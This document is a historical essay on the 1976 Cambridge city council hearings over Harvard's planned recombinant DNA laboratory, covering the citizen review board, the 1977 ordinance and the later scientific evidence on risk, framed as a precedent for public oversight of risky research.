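# The 1976 Cambridge recombinant DNA hearings as a precedent for public oversight of risky research

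## Why did a city council hold hearings on a university laboratory?

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings on a laboratory that Harvard University planned to build for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, and they usually copy it inside a host bacterium. The council called for a temporary halt to the research and set up a review board of residents to study the risks. In February 1977 the council turned the board's advice into city law, with rules stricter than the federal ones. Writers on AI governance now cite the episode when they argue that the public should have a say in scientists' decisions about risk.

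### The technique and the fears about it

The recombinant DNA technique was only a few years old. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the steps. A researcher extracts DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts both with enzymes that leave matching ends, so pieces from one source stick to pieces from the other. One of the two, the vector, carries the foreign piece into a host cell. The vector is usually a plasmid (a DNA molecule that bacteria carry outside their chromosomes) or the DNA of a virus. When the host divides, each new cell holds a copy. By 1976 researchers had put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*).

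Biologists liked working with *E. coli* because they knew it well, but it also lives in the human gut. Although the usual laboratory strain, K12, seldom settles there, Singer (1977) noted in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that it survives the trip through and might pass its plasmids to other bacteria on the way. One fear was that such bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics. Another was that they would carry tumour virus genes into the gut, where the DNA might enter human cells and help cause cancer.

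All of this was speculation, and the NIH stressed that nobody knew of any hazardous organism produced by the technique. It also expected other bacteria to outcompete most altered strains. The agency calculated that a strain making up 90 percent of a population but growing 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one part in a million within 207 generations, or about eight days. But it conceded that there was little experience to go on, and that confidence in its safety rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", which became the main point of contention in Cambridge.

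Scientists themselves had warned about the research. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg gave up his plan to implant the tumour virus. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later compared the situation to the time before Hiroshima and said it would be a disaster if one of the agents then in use turned out to cause cancer in people.

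Others soon asked for the materials to do the same thing. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published an open letter in *Science*, now known as the Berg letter, asking researchers everywhere to hold off from the experiments that looked most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this voluntary moratorium as universally observed.

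In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 members of the press and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on terms for resuming the research. They decided that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers, but that a few experiments should not be done. The NIH spent the next sixteen months turning these terms into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. Its announcement that day described them as stricter than the Asilomar terms (NIH, 1976). The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but not companies using their own money.

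### What the containment levels meant

The guidelines required a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for every experiment with *E. coli*. Physical containment, from P1 to P4, covered the room, the equipment and the staff's working habits. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, reflected how certain it was that the host bacterium and its added DNA would not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

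The table follows Singer's summary. Details of the P3 and P4 rooms come from *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that opposed the research. The examples for P1 to P4 are "shotgun" experiments, in which the researcher inserts a mixture of fragments from an organism's entire DNA and so cannot know in advance which genes are being inserted.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
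|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice | DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* |
| P2 | Special equipment and procedures to limit accidental escape | DNA from ordinary plants |
| P3 | Tighter limits on escape, including controlled access and lowered air pressure | DNA from birds, or from mammals other than primates |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, showers, and treatment of waste and air | DNA from primates |
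| EK1 | *E. coli* K12 with existing plasmids or viruses | The host for ordinary plant DNA |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside special laboratory conditions | Strain χ1776 with the plasmid pSC101 |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or primates | None as of January 1977 |

Experiments with primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Since nobody had an EK3 system, in practice they required P4, and few P4 facilities existed. A researcher who purified a fragment to 99 percent and showed that it held no harmful genes could drop one step on either scale. The guidelines banned some experiments at every containment level, including the transfer of genes for botulinum or diphtheria toxin and the deliberate release of altered organisms. Each university also had to set up an institutional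 biohazards committee to inspect its facilities and certify that they complied.

Harvard wanted a laboratory rated P3, the second-highest containment level. The rating sounded alarming, but Harvard thought it was low enough to put the laboratory in an existing building in the middle of a city.

### From a classified notice to City Hall

On 19 February 1976, a short notice appeared among the classified advertisements in the *Cambridge Chronicle*. It announced a public meeting, required by the city's permit process, about a grant to "renovate" space in Harvard's Biological Laboratories for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the local regulations, treats this low-key process as one reason for the trouble that followed, because it looked as if Harvard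 would settle the matter with hardly any public input.

Harvard's own biologists were already quarrelling over the proposed laboratory. Carroll Williams threatened to move his offices if the university built it, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might catch an infection. Strike reports in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the biologist George Wald, a Nobel laureate who was married to Hubbard, later complained that the building was 50 years old and had ants that nobody could get rid of. The ants mattered because the laboratory was meant to keep organisms from escaping.

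When a Harvard committee on research policy took up the plan, the worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch. The night before, she had seen *The Andromeda Strain*, a film in which a deadly microbe escapes containment in a supposedly secure laboratory. That detail comes from Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast that uses tape of the hearings.

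On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard". As quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the story warned that no Harvard official could guarantee the laboratory's safety and that several expected some microorganisms to escape. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, told the paper that it made no sense to talk only about Cambridge, because people came to Harvard from all over and an escaped organism would be a problem for the world. The city manager saw no need for the city to get involved, since nobody had raised a health issue.

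The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disagreed. Distillations credits Ackermann with bringing him the news, while Scheffler writes that one of the mayor's secretaries noticed the *Phoenix* article; both could easily be true. Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years. He had proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem, and had suggested that the university would keep alligators in a moat around a new building. He later explained that universities needed "constant pressure" because they could be very helpful to the city. In the press release announcing the hearings, he wrote of a creation that might turn on its creator.

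The hearings involved plenty of theatre, but that doesn't fully explain them. Vellucci's voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long resented having no say over hazardous workplaces near their homes. He suspected that his own father had died of a disease caused by such work. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT who testified against the laboratory, recalled that many of the mayor's relatives worked in the university laboratories, some of them washing glassware. These workers would have been exposed to an escaped organism before any professor was.

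Science for the People put these grievances in scientific terms. The group had grown out of the Vietnam War protests, and its Boston chapter had written to the scientists at Asilomar to demand public participation in their decisions. In the spring of 1976 its MIT members surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others about laboratory conditions, drawing attention to poor training, the lack of clean places to eat and the absence of occupational health services. The group also warned that exhaust from Harvard's planned facility would blow towards a daycare centre. The scientists at Asilomar had treated risk as something to manage inside the laboratory, but these complaints made it a matter for the neighbourhood as well.

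People in Cambridge could also remember a fatal laboratory accident. On 5 July 1965, a hydrogen explosion at an electron accelerator used by Harvard and MIT researchers injured eight people and killed one worker. In *The Inevitability of Discovery*, an opinion piece from the week after the second hearing, Cramer pointed out that Francis Pipkin, who had left the accelerator building three hours before the blast, now headed the committee that had approved the DNA facility. Pipkin said that Harvard now took more precautions.

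The city had the legal means to step in. Harvard needed its permission to build, and Massachusetts law gave towns broad powers to remove or prevent "causes of sickness". Ann Arbor, Michigan, had already considered regulating recombinant DNA before Cambridge did.

### The hearings

The first hearing opened on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and a banner read "No recombination without representation". Vellucci began by telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists. MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) includes the exchange.

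Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biochemist whose work was at stake, led the case for the laboratory. Branton was also on the panel. King and Hubbard spoke against the laboratory. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, brought the new guidelines. She had spent years urging her colleagues to be cautious, and she told the council she was surprised that people considered her unconcerned.

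Vellucci asked Ptashne, "Is there zero risk of danger?" Ptashne answered that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem then asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne said the chance was extraordinarily low, lower than the risks people take in crossing the street, and Clem told him that he had not answered the question.

Vellucci's question was close to a trap, because no honest scientist can promise zero risk, but Clem was right to ask what would happen after something went wrong. The guidelines Singer had brought required emergency plans for accidents and training for staff. Instead of citing them, Ptashne compared the risk to crossing a street, which was not a very good comparison because a person crossing a street has at least chosen to do so.

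King described MIT researchers pouring salmonella down the drain without decontaminating it. "In our labs, people get sick," he said. Vellucci asked whether scientists made mistakes or had accidents, whether anyone had bothered to write to the mayor, and whether the work would not be safer in a P4 laboratory with no people around. He told one Harvard biochemist that as a boy he had woken to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, into which the city's sewers overflowed. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were going up in Brookline, the dean's own town. The dean replied that he "would be sympathetic with the position you've taken".

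Scheffler sees the lasting importance of the hearings in how they changed the debate over recombinant DNA. Until then, people had discussed it as a danger to the world at large or as a hazard to laboratory workers. Vellucci and his colleagues made it a question of public health in one densely populated city, which a city council had the authority to act on.

Not all the councillors were sure that they should hold hearings. Saundra Graham asked "why this has been dropped in our laps" and concluded that something must be badly wrong if politicians had to settle a dispute among scientists. King replied that choosing a pipette is a scientific issue, but deciding whether to go ahead with the research is a social one, which belongs to the people who pay the taxes and bear the risk. In real cases, the two kinds of issue overlap. Whether P3 containment is good enough depends on both how likely an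 escape is and how much risk the neighbours should put up with, and nobody can sensibly answer the second question without some view on the first.

Clem decided that he could not judge the technical risk, so he looked at the process that had produced the safety rules. He asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military. She said the question was unexpected and off topic. Clem thought it was relevant because people with a stake in an activity should not regulate it. King compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. The comparison was unkind to Singer, and the NIH had in fact consulted experts in law, ethics and consumer affairs and heard from members of the public. But working scientists had drafted the rules, and some of them wanted to do the experiments.

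At the first hearing, Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA experiments in the city. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including many that nobody had ever called dangerous. By the eve of the second hearing, Vellucci had withdrawn the proposal and was asking for three months instead, according to Gould's *City Council To Decide DNA Question Soon*.

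In a letter to the council on 2 July, between the two meetings, Berg (1976) called the risks "largely conjectural", argued that the guidelines were stricter than any evidence warranted, and warned against "vigilante groups" who would suppress research. He also suggested that the city might join with its scientists to monitor compliance with the guidelines. His tone probably didn't win over many council members, but the suggestion was good and close to what Cambridge eventually did.

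The second hearing, on 7 July, drew another overflowing crowd. Hubbard said that she was "frankly terrified at the idea of playing evolution", according to Gizmodo. Richard Lewontin, a Harvard biologist, warned that ambitious researchers might carry out P4 experiments in a P3 room. William Petri, a research fellow, wanted the work to continue, but somewhere less crowded. Supporters of the laboratory brought in cancer researchers, which Cramer thought unfair because it made a vote for delay look like a vote for cancer. The historian of science Everett Mendelsohn countered that practical benefits were years away, so there was time to lower the risk first. Cramer also criticised Wald, an opponent of the laboratory, for spending most of his testimony on environmental causes of cancer.

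Both hearings dealt almost entirely with safety and hardly touched on the ethics of genetic engineering. Cramer regretted this but thought the ethics needed a national debate anyway. Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

### The vote and the moratorium

That night the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and also voted to create the review board. The tally comes from Science for the People, whose account appeared within a few months of the vote. It is consistent with a nine-member council, and the group, which wanted a far broader ban, had no obvious reason to understate its side's margin.

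The words "good faith" suggest a request that the universities agreed to honour rather than a law with penalties. Other evidence supports this reading. A television documentary of the period, excerpted by Distillations, describes the council as asking Harvard not to begin. When the time came for an extension, Daniel Hayes of the review board said that university scientists and his group had "mutually agreed" on it and had presented it to the council as a fait accompli. The request still had some force because the council could have used its public health powers if the universities had refused.

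Accounts disagree about what the moratorium covered. Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city, as does Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a newspaper article from about two years after the vote. Science for the People limits it to experiments at P3 and P4. The narrower version is much more likely. The group's main grievance was that lower-level experiments were continuing at Harvard and MIT, and it is unlikely to have made that up. In a letter of 6 August (Sullivan, 1976), the city manager also told the review board to consider research "at the P3 level of containment". The confusion may come from Vellucci's abandoned two-year proposal, which would have stopped all recombinant DNA work.

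Strike reported that the council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months, partly because it wanted to see the NIH's environmental impact statement first. The moratorium would then have lasted six months in total, ending in early January 1977. Vellucci planned to ask for another extension that month but did not propose it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA*. The research nevertheless stayed on hold until 7 February, when the council voted to let it proceed under the new rules. Chira's figure of "four more months" presumably counts up to that vote, and The Economist's *One city's concern* likewise put the total delay at seven months.

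## How did the citizen review board decide, and what became law?

The council left the choice of board members to the city manager, James Sullivan. He chose residents who did no recombinant DNA research and explained his decisions in a letter of 6 August 1976. Some people had urged him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral residents, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists because the subject was so complex. But the city had become involved only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and Sullivan doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He also worried about scientists with "a self interest in experimentation" controlling the experiments. Supporters and opponents could still testify before the board.

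Sullivan appointed nine people. He chose Francis Comunale, a doctor and the city's commissioner of health and hospitals, as chairman, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chairman. The others were John Brusch, a doctor certified in infectious diseases; Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker; Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun and nurse who was secretary to the board of a local hospital; Mary Nicoloro, who sat on a neighbourhood citizens' committee; Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor; William LeMessurier, a structural engineer; and Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a programme in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University.

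Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner when the rules took effect, later described the board as "made up primarily of lay citizens" in *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* (1990). Although no member did laboratory research, four had medical or nursing backgrounds, and Brusch knew a good deal about how infections spread, a large part of what the board had to judge.

Accounts differ on how many people served. Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site, counts seven, and Time counted eight. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article for Science for the People's magazine, explain that Sullivan's nine became eight when Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. He was the health commissioner, whom the board had to advise. That left four men and four women with votes, with Hayes in the chair, so the count of seven is probably a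 mistake.

Sullivan asked the board to consider whether research at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment, "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". This meant reviewing the NIH guidelines, containment methods, compliance monitoring and procedures for accidents such as fires. The board could hire consultants with his approval, and it could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT. It could not compel an answer, but the universities had good reason to cooperate while the council was deciding what to do about them.

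He also wanted the universities to invite the health commissioner to every meeting of their biohazards committees and to send him the minutes. The city made this request six months before it had a law on the subject.

### Four months of testimony

The board met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. Park and Thacher call the meetings "biweekly", which could also mean once a fortnight, but they add that members heard 75 hours of testimony. Fortnightly meetings, about nine in all, would have had to average more than eight hours, while twice-weekly meetings would have averaged a little over two. Some sessions were public and others closed. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. On 23 November the board held a debate between scientists from the two sides about the hazards.

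The members ran their inquiry rather like a trial. Scheffler describes a citizens' court in which the research had to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". This standard protects the defendant in a criminal trial, but the board used it to protect the residents, so doubts about safety counted against the research. The test was still easier to pass than Vellucci's "zero risk", because a doubt had to be reasonable.

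Even so, the research probably would not have passed if the board had applied the standard strictly. Krimsky, in comments printed alongside Park and Thacher's article, wrote that many of the scientists' assurances did not rest on hard data. Supporters argued from analogy and evolutionary theory, and extrapolated far from a few results. Some board members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold up in ordinary laboratories. The board seems to have dealt with its doubts by adding safeguards instead of rejecting the research.

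Cambridge Day gives a more favorable account of the supporters, reporting that they had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. Krimsky sat through the testimony and wrote about it within a year, so he is probably the better guide to what the members thought. But he was also close to Science for the People, and he may have been more suspicious than his colleagues.

### What the board recommended

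The board delivered its report on 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January. The members agreed that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that, according to Hayes, the precautions came from other groups' studies of the research.

The most important precaution was to use a host-vector system of at least EK2 in every P3 experiment. EK2 bacteria are too weak to survive outside special laboratory conditions except in tiny numbers. A University of Michigan study had proposed this precaution for all four levels of physical containment, but Michigan's regents had restricted it to P3 and P4 to save money. Hayes said board members expected some P4 experiments to move down to P3 laboratories in future, where weakened bacteria would provide a second barrier "at not much trouble to the researcher".

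Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, had no other reservation about the report. He thought the board was being too careful, because its P3 rules would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and he doubted that any of the other twelve NIH-funded sites had the same requirement. But Hayes had a point, because the containment levels reflected the NIH's judgment, which could change without Cambridge having any say.

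The board also advised the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to companies, pay for health monitoring and keep a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA. Krimsky explained that the guidelines dealt mainly with the short-term risk of spreading an organism, while some harms might take years to appear. A register would let epidemiologists look for those delayed harms.

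The board members wrote that the controversy also involved "profound philosophical issues" outside their charge, and they called for a wide public debate on them, including on "whether all knowledge is worth pursuing". They argued that the search for knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk unless "an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks", and that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" must not settle such matters. These views were compatible with letting the research go ahead, since the board objected to scientists making the decision alone and could still think this particular laboratory was safe enough.

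### The ordinance of February 1977

According to Dalton, Vellucci asked on 5 January for a further 90-day extension of the moratorium and got 30 days. That would explain why the research was still on hold on 7 February, when the council voted 9 to 0 to turn the board's recommendations into law.

Berger, an assistant attorney general of New York, points out in the law review article *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978) that the NIH could punish violations only by ending a researcher's grant. Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it.

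| | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | The NIH's laboratories and the researchers it funded | Everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
| Penalty | Loss of the grant | $200 a day and possible closure of the facility |
| Biological containment at P3 | Depended on the experiment | At least EK2 for every experiment |
| Experiments classed above P3 with EK2 | Allowed under stricter containment, apart from a few banned types | Banned |
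| Institutional biohazards committee | Required | Required, with technicians and at least one outside community member |
| City oversight | None | The Cambridge Biohazards Committee |

A fine of $200 a day would not have troubled Harvard very much, but the health commissioner's power to close the laboratory would have.

Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures and train all its laboratory staff in safety. It had to check the purity of its host strains and test the organisms it made for resistance to common antibiotics. As far as the technology allowed, it also had to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in its workers, including by monitoring their gut bacteria. If a worker developed an unusual illness, the institution had to investigate and report it to the commissioner. Several of these rules addressed complaints that technicians and their allies had been making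 since the spring.

The council also required that premises for P2 and P3 experiments be "effectively free of rodent and insect infestation". The rule had a practical basis. Berger cites testimony by George Wald that ants in Harvard's biology laboratories had once eaten the contents of some unwashed flasks and spread radioactive material around the building.

The Cambridge Biohazards Committee consisted of the health commissioner, a representative of the city's Health Policy Board and at least three people chosen by the city manager. It had to review every proposal for recombinant DNA research, inspect the laboratories and set up a way for their staff to report violations. The ordinance automatically adopted future changes to the NIH guidelines, except that if the NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level than it had in June 1976, the committee had to approve the experiment first.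 This addressed much of Hayes's worry about downgrading.

Time judged the city's standards "only slightly more strict" than the NIH's, while Chalfen believed that nowhere else in the world had such prohibitions. They were probably thinking of different experiments. The ordinance banned experiments above the limit of P3 with EK2, but for work up to P3 it mostly required safer hosts, more paperwork and more health checks.

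Cambridge banned any experiment that the NIH classed above P3 with EK2. This ruled out shotgun experiments with primate DNA, such as cutting up all the DNA in a human cell and inserting the mixture of fragments into *E. coli*, which in practice required P4. The NIH guidelines allowed these experiments in a P4 facility, but Cambridge would have banned them even if the city had one. A biologist could instead use a purified, harmless fragment, which lowered the requirement from P4 to P3 and made the work permissible in Cambridge.

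The difference mattered to David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT. Scheffler found a letter in which Baltimore told MIT's provost that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" standards but forbidden by the city. Chalfen had little sympathy for such complaints. If scientists lacked safe enough organisms for an experiment, he thought this was "a motivation to create them".

### Vellucci's last attempt

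Vellucci still wanted to ban the research completely. On 7 February he proposed a ban as an amendment to the ordinance, but it failed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that he then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance, but produced an affidavit saying he had done so only after his own proposal lost. He also read out a letter asking Senator Edward Kennedy for a congressional investigation and an end to NIH funding for the research.

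It is unclear how close the city came to a ban. According to Park and Thacher, a proposal to ban P3 and P4 research indefinitely lost by 6 votes to 5, but that is 11 votes, and the council had only nine members.

Barbara Ackermann, who had steered the board's proposals through the council, thought the city could not stop the research anyway. If scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. She told The Harvard Crimson afterwards that a ban would not have been "a serious crime", but that other cities would take the moderate decision more seriously than a ban.

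The fiercest argument that night was over who should pay for the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, which Vellucci expected to cost between $11,000 and $24,000 a year. He wanted Harvard and MIT to pay, but Councillor Francis Duehay replied that an institution should not pay for its own regulation. Clem had raised much the same objection against the NIH at the first hearing.

### Could residents judge the science?

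Many scientists thought the exercise was a mistake. Berger quotes William McGill, the president of Columbia University, who said that persuasive argument could not settle scientific questions and that safety required "objective analysis of experimental results by our best scientific minds". Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, predicted "brush fires" if communities helped decide what counted as a biohazard.

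One of Berger's two replies was that juries regularly judge disputes after hearing both sides, and that legislators had coped with technical subjects such as air pollution and nuclear power. The comparison with a jury is weaker than it looks, because a jury decides what happened in a single case, with a judge to rule on the evidence, while the board had to recommend rules for experiments that nobody had yet done.

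His better reply was that scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. Berger added that biologists who work with dangerous organisms get used to risks that the public would refuse, and that competition for results and grants tempts them to cut corners. The EK2 rule shows how the work can be divided. The precaution came from the Michigan study, and the residents of Cambridge decided that the extra safety was worth the inconvenience.

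Krimsky, who served on the board, called it a "singularly important counter-example" to the view that citizens could not grasp a technical dispute. Praise from Wald and Meselson is more persuasive, because they disagreed about the research. Wald said that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Meselson liked the spirit of the report and hoped that it would not "degenerate into politics".

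The board's independence had a drawback. According to an account quoted by Scheffler, the members' backgrounds ensured that they never worried about the universities losing grants or researchers leaving the city. This protected them from a pressure that a panel of scientists would have felt. But losing research matters, and a board that ignores that loss could easily make rules that are too strict. The Cambridge board's rules were mostly moderate, perhaps because it borrowed them from people who had to consider the effect on research.

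Park and Thacher admired the board but doubted that other cities could count on the same result. It depended on a city manager willing to appoint independent people and on experts on both sides, including technicians who knew what went on in laboratories. Cambridge had two major universities with many biologists who were willing to disagree in public. A town with one large employer and no dissenting professors would have found it much harder to test what the experts told it.

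### What Sullivan's charge left out

Some critics thought the board had answered too narrow a question. While it was still meeting, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) argued that public debate should determine the researchers' goals as well as their safety rules. The editors wrote that the United States had built the atomic bomb in too much of a hurry to debate the risks of nuclear power, but that there was no such rush this time. Park and Thacher wanted the board to ask who would profit from genetic engineering, who would bear the risks and what alternatives people were ignoring. But they admitted that it would have been "bizarre" for the members to widen the inquiry on their own initiative.

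Sullivan had a good practical reason to focus on health. State law let the city act against "causes of sickness" but gave it no comparable power over the purposes of biological research. Scientists were also beginning to claim a constitutional right to free inquiry. Berger notes that no court had yet ruled on whether the First Amendment protected research, but that states had traditionally regulated activities that might cause physical harm. An ordinance on containment would have been much easier to defend than one against experiments whose aims the council disliked.

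The complaint about ecological damage is harder to answer, because damage to crops or wildlife is a safety issue too, but Sullivan had asked only about public health within the city. The NIH guidelines had a similar weakness. As Berger points out, they generally required more containment the more closely related the source of the DNA was to humans. This did not account for a possible blight on the plants and animals that people eat. Cambridge copied that ranking into its own law.

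## What did the rules do to research, industry and public safety?

At first, the rules mainly delayed biologists' work. David Baltimore complained about them to MIT's provost, writing, "We need to be cloning now." Scheffler considers him lucky, because MIT had a finished P3 laboratory. Harvard was still building one, so its biologists had to look for bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away. Chalfen, the health commissioner, conceded that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues in other cities.

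Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the new biotechnology company Biogen, feared that Cambridge's rules would hold up his laboratory. He arranged through Biogen to go to Britain and do some pivotal gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare research centre.

The city was only partly to blame for this. Laboratories take time to build, and Harvard had never planned a P4 facility, so anyone who wanted to do shotgun experiments with human DNA in 1977 would have had to leave Cambridge whatever the council decided. The complaints also come from people who were competing with rivals and disliked the rules. They are good evidence that the ordinance hindered some research, but weak evidence of how much.

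### What scientists learned about the hazard

The evidence that would have helped the council most came after its vote. In June 1977, four months after the ordinance passed, 45 specialists in infectious disease and microbiology met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss *E. coli* K12, the usual laboratory strain. According to a 1981 summary by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, they concluded that K12 did not flourish in the human gut, and that nobody had shown that the plasmids allowed under the NIH guidelines could spread from it to other *E. coli* there. They also concluded that K12 did not become a harmful strain even when researchers used standard genetic techniques to give it traits known to make bacteria virulent.

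The last finding, that scientists apparently couldn't make K12 dangerous on purpose, is probably the most reassuring, because critics had worried that a stray piece of foreign DNA might do so by accident. Specialists explained that a microbe needs many traits working together to cause disease, so one added piece of DNA is unlikely to be enough.

Another experiment dealt with tumour viruses, which had started the controversy. Researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They designed the test as a worst case. A few molecules of polyoma DNA can cause tumours when injected directly into an animal, so even a tiny leak from the bacteria into the mice's cells should have shown up. The mice developed no tumours. Some combinations of free plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections, which suggests that keeping the DNA inside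 the bacteria protected the mice.

Most specialists took this to mean that other tumour viruses would also be harmless in *E. coli*, because polyoma was the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. Some objected that polyoma might be a special case, and the NIH's recombinant DNA committee heard a proposal to repeat the test with several other viruses. The Office of Technology Assessment asked how many viruses would be enough. One seems rather few, although no number could satisfy someone who wanted proof of zero risk, as Vellucci had.

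European scientists thought the NIH was treating the safer way of studying viruses as the more dangerous one. John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization, whose recollections appear on EMBO's website, argued that keeping tubes of whole virus particles, which had evolved to infect, was the riskiest way to study a virus, and that putting the genes in a plasmid inside *E. coli* was far safer. A workshop at Ascot, England, in early 1978 reached much the same conclusion. Critics replied that bacteria might give viruses a new way to spread, but there was no evidence that viruses could readily escape from the bacteria and then cause infection.

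Scientists could also estimate the effects described in some of the more alarming stories. Newspapers had suggested that *E. coli* carrying the human insulin gene might colonise people and upset their hormones. Participants at a 1980 workshop assumed that such bacteria had replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's gut, devoted 30 percent of their protein production to proinsulin (the molecule from which the body makes insulin), and passed all of it into the blood. The person would get 0.6 units of insulin a day on top of the 25 to 30 units that a body normally makes. A similar calculation for interferon, a protein that doctors were testing against cancer, was less reassuring. The bacteria might release as much as the maximum daily dose used in treatment, and nobody knew the long-term effects of that.

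The NIH responded by loosening its rules. Curtiss (1977), a member of its recombinant DNA committee who had agreed to the voluntary moratorium, came to regard K12 experiments as harmless and called for easier containment requirements. The main change came in January 1979, when revised guidelines greatly eased containment for K12, according to the National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*, from the papers of the NIH's director. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote of the "virtual abolition" of federal monitoring.

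Several questions were still open when the NIH relaxed its rules in 1979. It did not publish the details of a formal programme of risk research until that year. Nearly all the evidence concerned one species of bacterium, and companies were likely to use others, as well as yeast. Scientists still agreed that nobody should put genes for known toxins into bacteria. Little was known about the health of the people who did the work, because the NIH left each institution to decide whether to monitor its staff. Cambridge's ordinance had already made health monitoring a requirement.

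Mark Ptashne was therefore mostly right about the size of the risk when he testified in 1976. But he could not yet point to these results, and the council would have been reckless to assume them. There is also little evidence that Cambridge's rules kept anyone safe. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no harm from the technique by 1981, although only a few places in the country had local rules, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crises linked to it since, in the city or elsewhere. If other cities were fine without the extra precautions, Cambridge probably would have been too. The rules were a precaution against harm that, at least from K12, turned out to be very unlikely.

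### How Biogen revived the ordinance

By the end of the 1970s, the city was barely enforcing its rules. In the spring of 1979, the chair of the Cambridge Biohazards Committee warned that the committee was losing so many members that it would soon no longer be properly constituted. In 1980, Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory, and its letter revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the rules two years before.

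McKibben, in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, traced the cancellation of the DNA rules to a 1978 ordinance on the post of health commissioner. Vellucci thought that somebody connected with the universities had tampered with the ordinance, but a drafting error is more likely. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines to keep their grants, but the strictest recombinant DNA law in the country had lapsed for two years without anyone in the city government noticing.

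In November 1980 the council re-enacted the ordinance and recalled the review board to study manufacturing. After a meeting in Geneva in 1978, Biogen's founders had set up headquarters in Switzerland and planned laboratories in several countries so that no single city or nation could stop the company's work. One investor warned against Cambridge because of its biohazards committee. "If the city does not want us, we will go elsewhere," Andre Muller, a Biogen executive, told the press.

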